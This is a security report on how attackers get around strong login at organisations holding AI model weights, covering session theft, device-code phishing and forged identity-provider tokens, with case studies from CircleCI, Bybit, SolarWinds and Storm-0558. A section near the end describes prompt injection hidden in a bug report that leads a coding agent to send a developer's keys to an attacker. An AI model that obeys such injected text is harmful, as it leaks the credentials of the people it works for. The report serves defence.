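**Fallback to a weaker method.** The same hackers then targeted other accounts, whose owners had already registered devices. After gaining administrator rights, they changed a setting so that the organisation's computers could no longer reach the second-factor service. This disabled the second factor, because the software's default was to accept the password alone when the service was unreachable, so that an outage wouldn't lock out the whole staff.

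An outside attacker can use a fake login page to exploit a fallback login method. In 2025, researchers at the security company Proofpoint demonstrated a relay that identifies itself to Microsoft's login page as a browser without passkey support. Microsoft's page then offers another method, such as a code, and the relay can pass that code on. At the time, Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique, perhaps because so many accounts still had no passkey to get around.

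**Device-code phishing.** Televisions and meeting-room screens have no convenient keyboard, so many services let a user log them in from another device. The screen shows a short code, the user enters it on the service's genuine website, and the service opens a session on the screen. In the phishing version, the attacker's computer requests the code and the attacker sends it to the victim with a pretext. When the victim enters the code and logs in, the service opens the session on the attacker's computer.

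The victim signs in on the real site, so every WebAuthn check passes. The service then issues the session to the attacker's computer, which requested it. In February 2025 Microsoft described a campaign of this kind by a group it calls Storm-2372, which it believed was working in Russia's interest. The group approached people in government, defence and other fields through messaging apps, posed as someone important, and sent the code in an invitation to an online meeting.

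In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft saw early signs that device-code phishing was spreading, sometimes through a criminal service called EvilTokens, though not yet on the scale of more familiar email attacks.

Cloud services let users connect outside apps to their data, and attackers can persuade users to approve a malicious one. The user approves a list of permissions once, and the app receives its own token, which works without any further login. According to Mandiant, a group called UNC6040 spent the first half of 2025 phoning employees and persuading them to approve an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate app. The group then used the app to copy their organisations' data, and others later threatened to publish it.

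Google, which had reported no phished staff accounts in 2018, still lost data through a phone call in this campaign. In August 2025 it disclosed that the attackers had reached one of its corporate databases at Salesforce, a supplier of customer-management software. They took mostly basic contact details of small businesses before Google cut them off. Google did not describe the call or how the employee had logged in, so the case doesn't prove that anyone who logged in with a security key approved the app.

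None of the five depends on a flaw in FIDO2, and a company can prevent much of this itself. It can switch off device-code login for staff who don't need it, let only administrators approve new apps, and refuse every weaker login method. Account recovery is harder to secure because people do lose their keys. It helps to issue two keys at the start and to have a colleague who knows the person confirm any reset.

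### Did strong login move the attackers?

Security companies often say that when defenders block one way in, attackers switch to another. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* argues that thieves turn to session tokens, authentication cookies and account recovery procedures as passwords become less useful to them.

The idea is plausible and seems to fit the falling shares of phishing and stolen credentials. But Trend Micro credits several defences, including less password reuse, ordinary second factors and tighter session control, and describes passkeys only as "gaining traction". Even if the whole account is right, phishing-resistant login may have played only a small part.

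Phishing's smaller share of break-ins also doesn't mean that attackers are phishing less. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter of 2026. CPO Magazine reports that phishing succeeded more often than before in Verizon's data.

#### Growth elsewhere

A route's share can shrink because another route grew. Take 100 breaches, of which 20 began with an exploited flaw. Suppose that exploits rise to 36 the next year and nothing else changes. Exploits now make up

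$$\frac{36}{116} \approx 31\%$$

which is the rise Verizon reported. Credential abuse stood at 22% in Verizon's previous edition. In this example it would slip to 22 out of 116, or 19%, without a single case fewer. The reported figure is 13%, so growth in exploits could account for about a third of the drop.

The growth in exploits has plausible causes unrelated to login. CPO Magazine reports that Verizon's researchers mainly blame slow patching, as the average time to fix a flaw rose by almost two weeks. Attackers have also become faster. In a summary of its latest defence report, Microsoft (2026) gives a median of under 24 hours between the discovery of a flaw in the wild and a working attack, and expects a record 72,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026. An attacker who can break directly into a server has less need to phish the staff, whatever kind of login they use.

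Mandiant's figures are harder to explain this way. Email phishing's share fell from 14% to 6%. For the number of phishing cases to have held steady, total cases would have had to grow to 2.3 times their earlier number, but Mandiant's hours of investigation rose only from about 450,000 to 500,000. The share of exploits also barely changed, from 33% to 32%. So the number of Mandiant's clients who traced a break-in to an email did fall.

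#### Changed categories and missing evidence

Stronger logins may not be why attackers moved from phishing to phone calls. Mandiant's definition of phishing includes messages that trick people into downloading malware, which security keys are not designed to stop. Better email filters would reduce both these attacks and those that use fake login pages. Mandiant notes that attacks by a live caller hold up better against automated technical controls, which explains the move to phone calls as well as the use of security keys does.

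Some of the change comes from how incidents are counted. Verizon attributes part of the fall in credential abuse to a new method that puts pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust) in its own category. Mandiant also refined its categories to separate phishing by live callers from phishing by email. Together, the two made up 17% of cases in 2025, more than email phishing alone the year before.

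Mandiant generally uses the category "stolen credentials" when the earliest evidence of an intrusion is someone logging in with valid details. The intruder may have got them from an infostealer, a leaked database or a criminal forum, and investigators may never find out which. The category therefore partly reflects missing evidence, and it would shrink if investigators got better at tracing the earlier steps, even with no change in what attackers do.

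Infostealer counts have a similar problem. They depend on which criminal markets a company watches, and they omit valuable logs that thieves keep private.

Flare reports that total malware infections fell by 20% in a year, while the share exposing enterprise credentials rose from about 6% in early 2024 to nearly 14% in late 2025. General growth in malware can't explain that pattern. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Flare sees the rise as a sign that attackers' behaviour and incentives have changed. But Flare's own report also attributes it to more companies adopting central identity providers. If more employees have a company login saved in their browsers, the same malware will collect more of these logins even if attackers haven't changed targets.

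#### Whose break-ins are in the sample

Mandiant's data covers only the break-ins it was hired to investigate. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition*, financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41% of the attackers it observed between 2024 and 2025, while espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%. If espionage groups prefer different entry routes from criminals, the share of break-ins using each route would have changed even if no group had changed its methods.

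The sample of victims matters even more for the claim that phishing-resistant login pushes attackers to other methods, because Mandiant's and Verizon's shares don't separate companies that require such login from those that still accept codes. Mandiant warns that live callers often get past "traditional" second factors, which suggests that many of the victims had no security keys. Attackers who phoned those companies weren't responding to keys there, though they may have started calling because of keys they met elsewhere.

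#### Card fraud as a parallel

Payment card fraud is a better-measured case. Banks issue cards with a chip that is very hard to copy, but the chip does nothing when a customer types the card number into a website. In the United States, most of the switch to chips came around October 2015, when card networks made shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit-card fraud. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

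The Federal Reserve's figures are much better evidence than the break-in shares because they measure both routes in dollars, so a fall in one doesn't automatically raise the other. The timing also fits a shift from in-person to remote fraud. But remote fraud rose by about $1.2 billion while in-person fraud fell by $0.8 billion. Even if all $0.8 billion had moved online, a third of the increase would still need another cause, and people were buying more online every year anyway.

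#### A comparison that would show cause

To test displacement properly, someone would need to count break-ins by route at companies that introduced security keys, and at similar companies that didn't, before and after the change. For each route $r$, the effect would be

$$D_r = (K_{r,\text{after}} - K_{r,\text{before}}) - (N_{r,\text{after}} - N_{r,\text{before}})$$

where $K$ is the number of break-ins per thousand employees at the companies with keys and $N$ the number at the others. General growth raises both and cancels out. If keys work and attackers change route, $D$ should be negative for fake login pages and positive for help-desk resets, malicious apps and stolen sessions. If keys simply stop attackers, the first will be negative and the rest close to zero.

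Companies don't adopt keys at random, however. They often buy them because they have just been attacked or expect to be. A fairer test would introduce keys department by department in random order, and record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Large employers could have done this during their own rollouts. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports 99.97% coverage of phishing-resistant login in the company's own environment, which is excellent protection but leaves almost nobody without it as a comparison group.

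Attackers can also change victims instead of routes. If phishing fails against Cloudflare, a gang that wants money can move on to the next company on its list. Companies without security keys then get more break-ins, and the sum above is misleading. But if phishing fails for an attacker who wants the weights of one particular model, that attacker must either give up or find another way into the same organisation. The average over thousands of ordinary victims therefore probably understates how much displacement to other routes an AI company should expect.

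## Case reports: malware that uses a session after login

An attacker who can't phish an engineer may still get malware onto the engineer's laptop, as happened to devices at OpenAI in May 2026. The malware waits until the engineer has logged in, and the attacker then uses the session without having to defeat the security key.

Some malware copies the session token so that the attacker can use it on another machine. An ordinary token works for whoever presents it until it expires, even if the engineer's laptop is switched off. In 2024 Microsoft estimated that there were 39,000 token theft incidents a day, but said password attacks still compromised far more accounts.

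The attacker can also act from the engineer's laptop without copying the token. Malware can send requests through the engineer's browser or run commands under the engineer's account, so the requests come from the usual device, network address and session. The attacker can act only while the laptop is on, and the malware may leave traces there, but there is no login from an unfamiliar place to notice. Most countermeasures work far better against copied tokens than against an attacker who stays on the laptop.

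### CircleCI, December 2022

CircleCI runs a service that automatically builds and tests other companies' software. To do this, it stores customers' secrets, such as the tokens and keys that automated jobs use to access the customers' own systems.

According to CircleCI's post-mortem (2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. The malware stole the cookie for a single sign-on session after the engineer had passed the second-factor check. The attacker could then use the cookie to impersonate the engineer remotely and reach some of the company's production systems.

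The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production, so the attacker could use the stolen session to do the same. The attacker explored the systems on December 19 and copied customers' tokens, keys and other settings on December 22. CircleCI had encrypted all of this data in storage, but the attacker extracted the encryption keys from a running process. Model weights have the same weakness, because a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model. RAND defines five security levels, from SL1 against amateurs to SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It does not ask for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a processor is working on it, until SL4.

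CircleCI learned of the break-in from a customer, who reported suspicious activity on December 29, 13 days after the infection and a week after the attacker took the data. By January 4 the company had worked out how the attacker got in, and it shut off the engineer's access that afternoon. When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to their other systems, but the company had no way of knowing the full number.

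CircleCI doesn't say what kind of second factor the engineer used. The stolen cookie was for a session that began with a genuine login, so it would have been just as useful to the thief if the engineer had used a hardware key.

A security key could have helped after login if the production systems had required another touch before issuing an access token. An attacker with only a cookie would then have been blocked, or would have had to go back to the laptop and get the engineer to touch the key. CircleCI later added extra login checks for the few employees who kept production access, citing a stolen single sign-on session as the reason.

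### Safe and Bybit, February 2025

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Bybit moved its reserves with Safe{Wallet}, a web application in which several people must approve each transfer. The attackers first targeted a developer at Safe, the company that makes it.

*Bit ByBit*, the security company Elastic's reconstruction of the theft, dates the infection of the developer's laptop to February 4. The developer ran a seemingly harmless program that gave the attackers control of the machine through a flaw in a software library. A day later they were inside Safe's account at its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Safe's statement, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), describes the "hijacking of AWS session tokens" to get past the second factor.

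Safe required developers to repeat the second-factor check every 12 hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The attackers tried and failed to register their own second-factor device, so they took the developer's active session tokens instead. Those tokens expired twice a day, so the attackers presumably returned to the laptop for new ones. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they kept to the developer's working hours. Their activity would have looked normal then, and fresh tokens would have been available.

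On February 19 the attackers altered Safe's web application. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that it worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transfer. Two days later Bybit's signers reviewed and approved what looked like a routine internal transfer but was a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Clean files were back on Safe's site two minutes after the theft, according to the investigators' interim findings in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

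Nobody noticed anything for 17 days, until $1.5 billion was gone. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an AI company might not notice even after the theft.

A security key at login would have changed very little in this attack. Safe already required a second factor, and the attackers used sessions in which the developer had passed that check. Safe could have done more to stop the attack by requiring a fresh key check, or a second developer's approval, for any change to the live application.

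Bybit required several people to approve a transfer. This is a form of multiparty authorization, which RAND recommends for access to weights at SL3 and above. The rule failed because the signers relied on the same altered page. Their approvals were genuine, and more signers using that page would not have helped.

### Short sessions and device checks

The main countermeasures compare as follows:

| Countermeasure | Copied token on another machine | Misuse from the infected laptop |
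|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | Works until the token expires | Continues in the next session |
| Device and network checks | Fails wherever the service makes the check | Continues unless security software finds the malware |
| Token bound to the device | Fails, at the latest when a short-lived cookie expires | Continues |
| Fresh key check for a sensitive action | Fails at that action | Has to wait for a touch or provoke one |

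Short sessions work best against thieves who steal once and leave. If a session lasts for time $T$ and the theft happens at a random moment within it, the thief has $T/2$ left on average, or six hours under Safe's rule. A criminal who buys the token a week later cannot use it. But malware that stays on the laptop can steal each new token.

Even a few hours may be enough to copy a large file. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes

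$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about two and a quarter hours, unless the company limits how fast data can leave. Sessions much shorter than that would annoy the staff, who would have to log in several times before lunch.

Microsoft advises companies to admit only compliant devices, meaning company-managed laptops that security software rates as low risk, and to accept sessions only from the company's own network. CircleCI traced its attacker to commercial VPN services and rented data-centre machines, so a network check on each request would probably have stopped the copied cookie from working there.

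Exchange Online and SharePoint Online can cut off a session in near real time when it is used from a network that isn't allowed, but not every service checks each request, and many other applications need their own controls.

A check of a laptop's health can miss malware that the software running the check doesn't detect. CircleCI's antivirus didn't recognise the malware, so the infected laptop might well have passed as compliant. Microsoft accepts that attackers inside the network remain a risk, but argues that forcing them to work from there makes them much easier to catch.

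### Tokens bound to a key on the device

Browsers have to keep cookies somewhere, and malware with the same rights as the browser can read them. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent this theft on any operating system. Their team at Google therefore tries to make the stolen cookie useless. In Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a session works like this:

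1. After the login, the website asks the browser to bind the session. The browser creates a new key pair, keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, and sends the site the public key.
2. The site issues a cookie that soon expires.
3. When it expires, the browser uses the private key to sign a challenge from the site, and receives a new cookie.

A thief who copies the cookie can use it only briefly, until it expires. Renewing it requires a signature made with a private key that stays in the chip.

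Other software needs a different arrangement, because many programs present access tokens instead of browser cookies. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one in which the program signs every request. Leaving out some formatting, the proof that accompanies a request is

$$p = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(m,\, u,\, t,\, j,\, \text{SHA-256}(\text{token})\big)$$

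where $k$ is the program's private key, $m$ the type of request, $u$ the address it goes to, $t$ the time and $j$ a number used only once. The server rejects a stolen token that arrives without a matching proof.

Malicious code inside the program can prepare proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker, who uses them later from another machine. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose, but the standard makes this requirement optional.

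Microsoft's version, token protection, works at the identity provider. When a user registers a device with Entra ID, the device receives a long-lived token that it uses to access many applications. Microsoft binds this token to the device, and a company can configure Entra ID to refuse unbound tokens. Token protection does not cover the tokens that applications then issue for their own sessions, so Microsoft uses network checks for those instead.

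#### Deployment in late 2026

DBSC became publicly available in Chrome for Windows in April 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reports that it has been on by default there since May 28 for customers of Workspace, Google's office software. Ackerman and colleagues observed a "significant reduction" in the theft of sessions protected by DBSC, but gave no figures.

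Mac users are getting Device Bound Session Credentials gradually. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, found that his own browser was in a control group for which Google had switched off key generation. Microsoft helped design the standard and ran a trial in its Edge browser. Microsoft's *Device Bound Session Credentials* lists the trial as expiring in October 2025.

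Websites have to add support for DBSC, and if either the site or the browser lacks it, the session silently continues with an ordinary cookie. This makes DBSC easy to introduce, but it can also lead companies to overestimate their protection. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults at the monitoring service Report URI that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything appeared to work. A company that relies on binding needs to check that its sessions are bound.

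According to Entra Diff's *Token Protection* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, token protection became generally available in August for installed apps on Macs, iPhones and iPads, as it already was on Windows. However, it mainly covers Microsoft's email, file-sharing and meeting products.

Token Protection is still in preview for browser applications. Microsoft's *Token Protection deployment guide* lists five supported sites, all for administration or customer support. While the policy is in force, users can't reach unsupported sites, which include Azure AI Studio and Azure OpenAI Studio. The policy covers only Windows and Apple devices, so an engineer on a Linux workstation needs some other protection. It also doesn't work for someone who logs in to the laptop with one account and opens a resource with another, as administrators often do.

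These gaps would have mattered in both break-ins. DBSC is designed to stop attackers from using stolen browser cookies like CircleCI's, but the cloud credentials taken from the Safe developer work outside the browser, and DBSC doesn't bind them to a device.

Malware can also exploit single sign-on. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), notes that most identity providers don't require a password again when the user is already logged in. Malware can therefore visit a second site in the background, have the identity provider confirm the user's identity, and start a new session there with a key the malware made itself. The attacker can then move both the session and its key to another machine. As of April 2026, Google was still developing a fix that would make the second site accept only the key already bound to the identity provider's session.

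### Why binding doesn't protect the infected laptop

The security chip keeps the private key from leaving the chip, but it still has to sign when the browser needs a new cookie. It cannot distinguish a request started by the engineer from one started by malware. W3C lists this problem as outside what DBSC tries to solve, since any program running as the user can probably still get signatures. Fett and colleagues likewise put malicious code inside the client program out of scope for DPoP, because that code can use the signing key as the program does.

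Malware that is already present when a session starts can bind the session to a key that the attacker controls.

W3C still expects a benefit, because malware that has to act on the laptop is easier to detect than an attacker working remotely. That seems right, but the size of the benefit depends on who is monitoring the laptop. At CircleCI, an attacker was on a company laptop for almost two weeks before a customer reported a problem.

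Malware on an engineer's laptop could help an attacker steal model weights without passing the files through the laptop, which would be slow for terabytes of data and would look odd. With the right permissions, the malware could use the open session for a minute to create a machine credential, or to start a job that copies the files from one cloud account to another. Either would keep working after the engineer closed the laptop. CircleCI's engineer had permission to create production tokens, and binding the engineer's session to the laptop would not by itself have bound the tokens created in it. A company therefore needs to restrict what an engineer's session can create as carefully as what it can read.

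### A fresh key check for every sensitive action

RAND's benchmark for SL2, the level meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, includes restrictions on sensitive interactions with the weights, such as requiring a FIDO login or hardware key. A strict company would require a new touch of the key for every such interaction, or whenever a short period, say 60 seconds, has passed since the last touch. Microsoft offers a similar control that lets a company require a new phishing-resistant login each time somebody activates an administrator role.

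This stops someone who has only a copied token, since the key is on the engineer's desk. It also limits what malware can do on an unattended laptop. Suppose an engineer touches the key 20 times in an eight-hour day, and each touch opens the sensitive systems for 60 seconds. They are then open for

$$\frac{20 \times 60\ \text{seconds}}{8 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}} \approx 4\%$$

of the working day and not at all overnight. With a single touch in the morning and a 12-hour session, they would be open the whole time.

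However, malware can wait for the next touch. If the touches are evenly spaced, the next one is never more than 24 minutes away, and 60 seconds is plenty of time for a program to issue a command. The malware can detect when the session opens, so it doesn't need to predict when the engineer will touch the key.

Requiring a touch before every action closes the 60-second window, and the site can reserve each WebAuthn challenge for one action so that a touch for one request can't authorise another. The harder problem is that the engineer can't see which action the touch will authorise, because the prompt names only the site. When the engineer clicks to open a test report, malware can request a copy of the weights instead. The engineer sees the expected prompt, with the right company's name on it, and touches the key.

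People are unlikely to catch this. Almost all the participants in Yadav and Seamons's study overlooked a prompt that named the wrong website, and here the prompt would name the right one.

The site could describe the action on the page before asking for the touch, but malware that controls the browser can change the description. Bybit's signers also saw a misleading page, although the attackers had altered it at the supplier rather than on the signers' machines. It would be safer to show the request on a separate device that receives it directly from the server and displays it in words a person can check, such as "copy all weight files to an outside account". The engineer would still have to read it, and becomes less likely to do so with every routine request, so it makes sense to save such approvals for the few actions that could expose the weights.

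Checks that require someone to touch a key also can't cover automated training jobs, which run on machine credentials with nobody present. If the checks become too tiresome, engineers may start using those credentials for their own work, which would leave the company worse off than before.

RAND doesn't expect key checks alone to stop these attacks. It leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, it tells defenders to assume that attackers have unauthorized access. Its recommendations for SL3, such as giving fewer people access and using software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, also reduce the risk from an outsider who has taken over an employee's device. Malware in an open session has the engineer's permissions, so it makes sense to defend against it much as one would against a dishonest engineer.

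### Coding agents with a developer's credentials

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands for a developer. It often runs on the developer's own machine under the developer's account. Unless restricted, the agent can then use the same credentials as the developer's other programs, including cloud tokens and keys saved in files.

The model receives the developer's instructions as text, along with everything else it reads, and it can't always tell the two apart. An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as a web page, a bug report or software documentation. For example, a developer might ask the agent to fix a bug, and the bug report might contain an instruction to collect the access keys on the machine and send them to the attacker. If the model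 follows that instruction, the attacker gets the keys without having put any malware on the laptop.

The countermeasures in the table do little to stop this. Antivirus software has no malicious program to find, and the device passes its checks because nothing is wrong with it. W3C's point about programs running as the user also applies to the agent, so a bound token doesn't stop it from acting as the developer. A fresh key check does interrupt the agent, but a developer who approves its requests all day may touch the key for a bad one too, and the prompt doesn't show which command comes next.

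It is safer to give the agent its own account, in an isolated environment that holds none of the developer's tokens, with access to the code it is working on but not to the weights. A misdirected agent can still damage that code, and the developer has to review its changes before they run anywhere with wider access.

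## Case reports: forged logins from a compromised identity provider

An attacker who can forge the identity provider's signed statement doesn't have to wait for the engineer to log in, as malware on a laptop does, because the systems behind single sign-on don't check the security key themselves. Russian state hackers forged such statements in 2020, and hackers linked to China did so in 2023. In 2025 a researcher found a flaw that would have let him impersonate users at almost any organisation using Microsoft's Entra ID.

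### What a service checks

After verifying the security key's signature, the identity provider writes a statement of its own and signs it. Many companies use an older format for this called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), while newer systems use tokens that do much the same job. Leaving out some formatting, the signature is

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{K}(u, v, t_1, t_2, m)$$

where $K$ is the provider's private signing key, $u$ the user, $v$ the service that the statement is for, $t_1$ and $t_2$ the times between which it is valid, and $m$ the login method. The service checks $\sigma$ with the provider's public key, checks its own name and the time, and lets the user in. It normally doesn't ask the provider whether the login took place. Even if $m$ records a security key, whoever holds $K$ can write that too.

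An attacker with the identity provider's signing key, $K$, can impersonate all 500 engineers to every service that relies on that provider for single sign-on, whereas impersonating them at the login page would require the private keys from 500 authenticators.

Attackers can also do this without stealing $K$. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes attackers who gained enough privileges to set up a fake sign-on system that the victim's services would accept. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) adds that these attacks don't exploit a flaw in the design of SAML. The design assumes that nobody else controls the components that check logins and sign statements, and the attacks violate that assumption.

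MITRE ATT&CK's *Forge Web Credentials*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes forgery from the theft of an existing token. The distinction matters to defenders because a company can end an engineer's stolen session, but a forger can then create another login for the same engineer or for someone else.

### The SolarWinds campaign, 2020

In 2020 hackers entered many organisations through a tampered update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The US government attributes the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

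Many organisations ran their own identity provider on a server in their own building, and their cloud services accepted its statements. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020) explains that the server typically stored the signing certificate with its private key. Anyone with administrator rights there could read the key from storage or memory. The hackers gained those rights on some victims' networks and took the key, which let them forge a statement for any user, valid for as long as they liked. In other cases, investigators couldn't work out how the hackers had obtained the key.

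To keep their access, the hackers then configured some victims' cloud systems to accept statements signed with certificates the hackers owned. They also added their own credentials to legitimate applications that already had permission to read email, such as archiving programs. These credentials would have kept working after a victim replaced its signing key, and the traffic blended in with the application's normal activity. At an AI company, an application with permission to read the weight files would be an obvious target for the same technique.

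The hackers usually relied on methods other than forgery. In *Weathering the Storm* (Smith, 2021), Microsoft's president told Congress that the company had notified 60 customers of a compromise, and that the hackers had forged SAML statements against 15% of the victims it had identified, which would be about nine organisations. Against the rest, they obtained credentials by other means, including guessing common passwords. Microsoft saw only attacks that reached its own cloud, so the true number of forgeries could be higher.

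By the time Microsoft blocked the malware, some back doors had been open for six to nine months. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in late 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. Smith said that without FireEye's openness, the campaign would probably still have been unknown in February 2021.

Victims who then looked for forged logins often had few records to search. According to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, standard Microsoft licences kept audit records for only 90 days. An organisation that relied on a standard licence could have lost all records of the first forgeries months before it knew to look for them.

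### Storm-0558, 2023

In the 2023 case, the hackers had a Microsoft signing key. The most detailed account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government body with members from industry, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the board describes it as an espionage group affiliated with China. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 with the group that attacked Google and other companies in 2009. In those attacks, the intruders looked for the source code of login systems and the places where companies kept their keys.

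Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mail. Two mistakes made it far more powerful than that:

- Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage, and had no alarm for keys that had grown too old.
- Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business signing keys in one combined list, but had not properly updated the software that checked signatures to tell them apart. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

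Together, the key and the second mistake let the hackers open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. They targeted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

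The State Department noticed the break-in on June 15, 2023. It paid for a premium licence that logged every access to a mailbox, and its security staff had written their own rule to flag unusual applications in that log. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and told Microsoft the next day. Few if any of the other victims paid for this logging. The Commerce Department learned of its break-in from Microsoft a week later and could not get records of what had happened before then.

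Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen a password or infected a device, and took ten days to realise that someone outside the company was signing tokens.

After Microsoft invalidated the key and the forged tokens stopped working, it saw the hackers turn almost immediately to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Such a switch is rarely observed directly, and it is a good reason to keep phishing-resistant login even though it couldn't have stopped the forgery.

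Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it publicly favoured one in which the key had leaked into a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft had found no such dump, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had pressed it. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left its secure environment through an operational error and that the hackers had then found it through an engineer's account.

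The hackers entered Microsoft's network in 2021 by infecting the device of an engineer at a company that Microsoft then bought, capturing a login token and replaying it. No direct evidence connects this intrusion to the stolen key. If the two are connected, replaying that token eventually enabled the hackers to forge logins for everyone.

The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies already used controls that would have helped prevent, limit or detect it.

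### The Entra ID flaw, 2025

An attacker could exploit the flaw CVE-2025-55241 without stealing a key. In *One Token to rule them all*, the security researcher Mollema (2025) describes finding it while preparing conference talks.

Microsoft's services sometimes act for a user when they call one another. For example, the email service could obtain an "actor token", signed by Entra ID, that allowed it to represent people in one customer organisation. It wrapped this token in an unsigned statement that named the user. The receiving service therefore had to accept any name in that statement for the 24 hours that the actor token lasted.

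An older Microsoft interface for managing accounts also failed to check whether the actor token and the named user belonged to the same organisation. Mollema could get a genuine token in his own test organisation and use it to act as an administrator in another. He needed the victim organisation's public ID number and an internal number for one of its users. Microsoft issued the user numbers in sequence, so he estimated that an attacker could guess one in minutes to hours.

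The victim's login rules, including any requirement to use a security key, did not apply to these tokens. Mollema says no setting would have protected an individual organisation. An attacker posing as an organisation's top administrator could have created new accounts and taken control of anything the organisation stored in Microsoft's Azure cloud, including any model weights.

Mollema tested the steps only in organisations where he had permission. He reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later, and he published his findings in September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists the maximum severity score of 10. It also lists CISA's classification of the flaw as having a proof of concept, one level below known exploitation. Microsoft's notice told customers that they did not need to do anything, which was true of the fix itself.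 SecurityWeek objects that the notice disguised how much harm a hostile state could have done.

Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This is only partly reassuring, because requesting the tokens and reading data through the old interface left no log entries. Changes to accounts usually did leave an entry, under the name of the impersonated administrator.

### The three cases compared

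| | SolarWinds campaign | Storm-0558 | Entra ID flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Exploited | Exploited | Demonstrated, with no known abuse |
| Who | Russia's SVR | Group affiliated with China | One researcher |
| What they needed | Administrator rights on the victim's network, then its signing key | A Microsoft signing key from 2016 and a faulty check | A test organisation and two guessable or public numbers |
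| Reach | The victim's own services | Nearly any Exchange Online mailbox | Nearly any Entra ID customer |
| How long | Back doors open for six to nine months | At least six weeks for some mailboxes | Fixed three days after the report; unknown how long it existed |
| How noticed | FireEye investigated its own break-in | The State Department's custom alert | The finder reported it |

In both exploited cases, a victim with unusually good security staff noticed the intrusion before the provider did, so an AI company shouldn't count on its provider to warn it.

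States were also behind both attacks, but someone who has the signing key doesn't need a state's resources to use the technique. The NSA warned in the longer version of its advisory, quoted by Schneier in *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*, that a wide range of attackers could be using stolen signing keys. Exploiting the Entra ID flaw took even fewer resources, though finding it took an expert.

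### Administrators and support staff

An attacker who can log in as an administrator of the identity provider may not need to forge anything. An administrator can typically reset an engineer's authenticators, exempt an account from the security-key rule, or make the company's services accept statements from another provider. In the SolarWinds campaign, the hackers took over top administrator accounts in some cases and signing keys in others, and either gave them lasting access.

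Microsoft advises companies to have few such administrators, grant their rights only when needed, and give them separate computers for this work. Okta, an identity provider, told its customers in *SAML Certificate Security* (2020) to review every administrator account that manages single sign-on. CISA notes that changes to the list of trusted providers are uncommon, which makes alerts on them particularly useful. A strict company could require two people to approve each change. It will still want an emergency account in case a faulty rule locks everyone out, and that account needs to be guarded as carefully as the signing key.

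The provider's own staff are harder for a customer to control. Support staff need some access to customers' systems or data to solve their problems, and attackers went through Okta's support operations in both 2022 and 2023. A customer can choose a provider that enters customers' accounts only with their approval, and can avoid sending it files that contain live session tokens, but can't check who is working at the provider's help desk.

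### Signing keys in hardware and regular replacement

The most direct defense against key theft is to generate the signing key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. Microsoft recommended hardware protection after the SolarWinds campaign. Such protection would have stopped the hackers from copying keys out of a server's memory.

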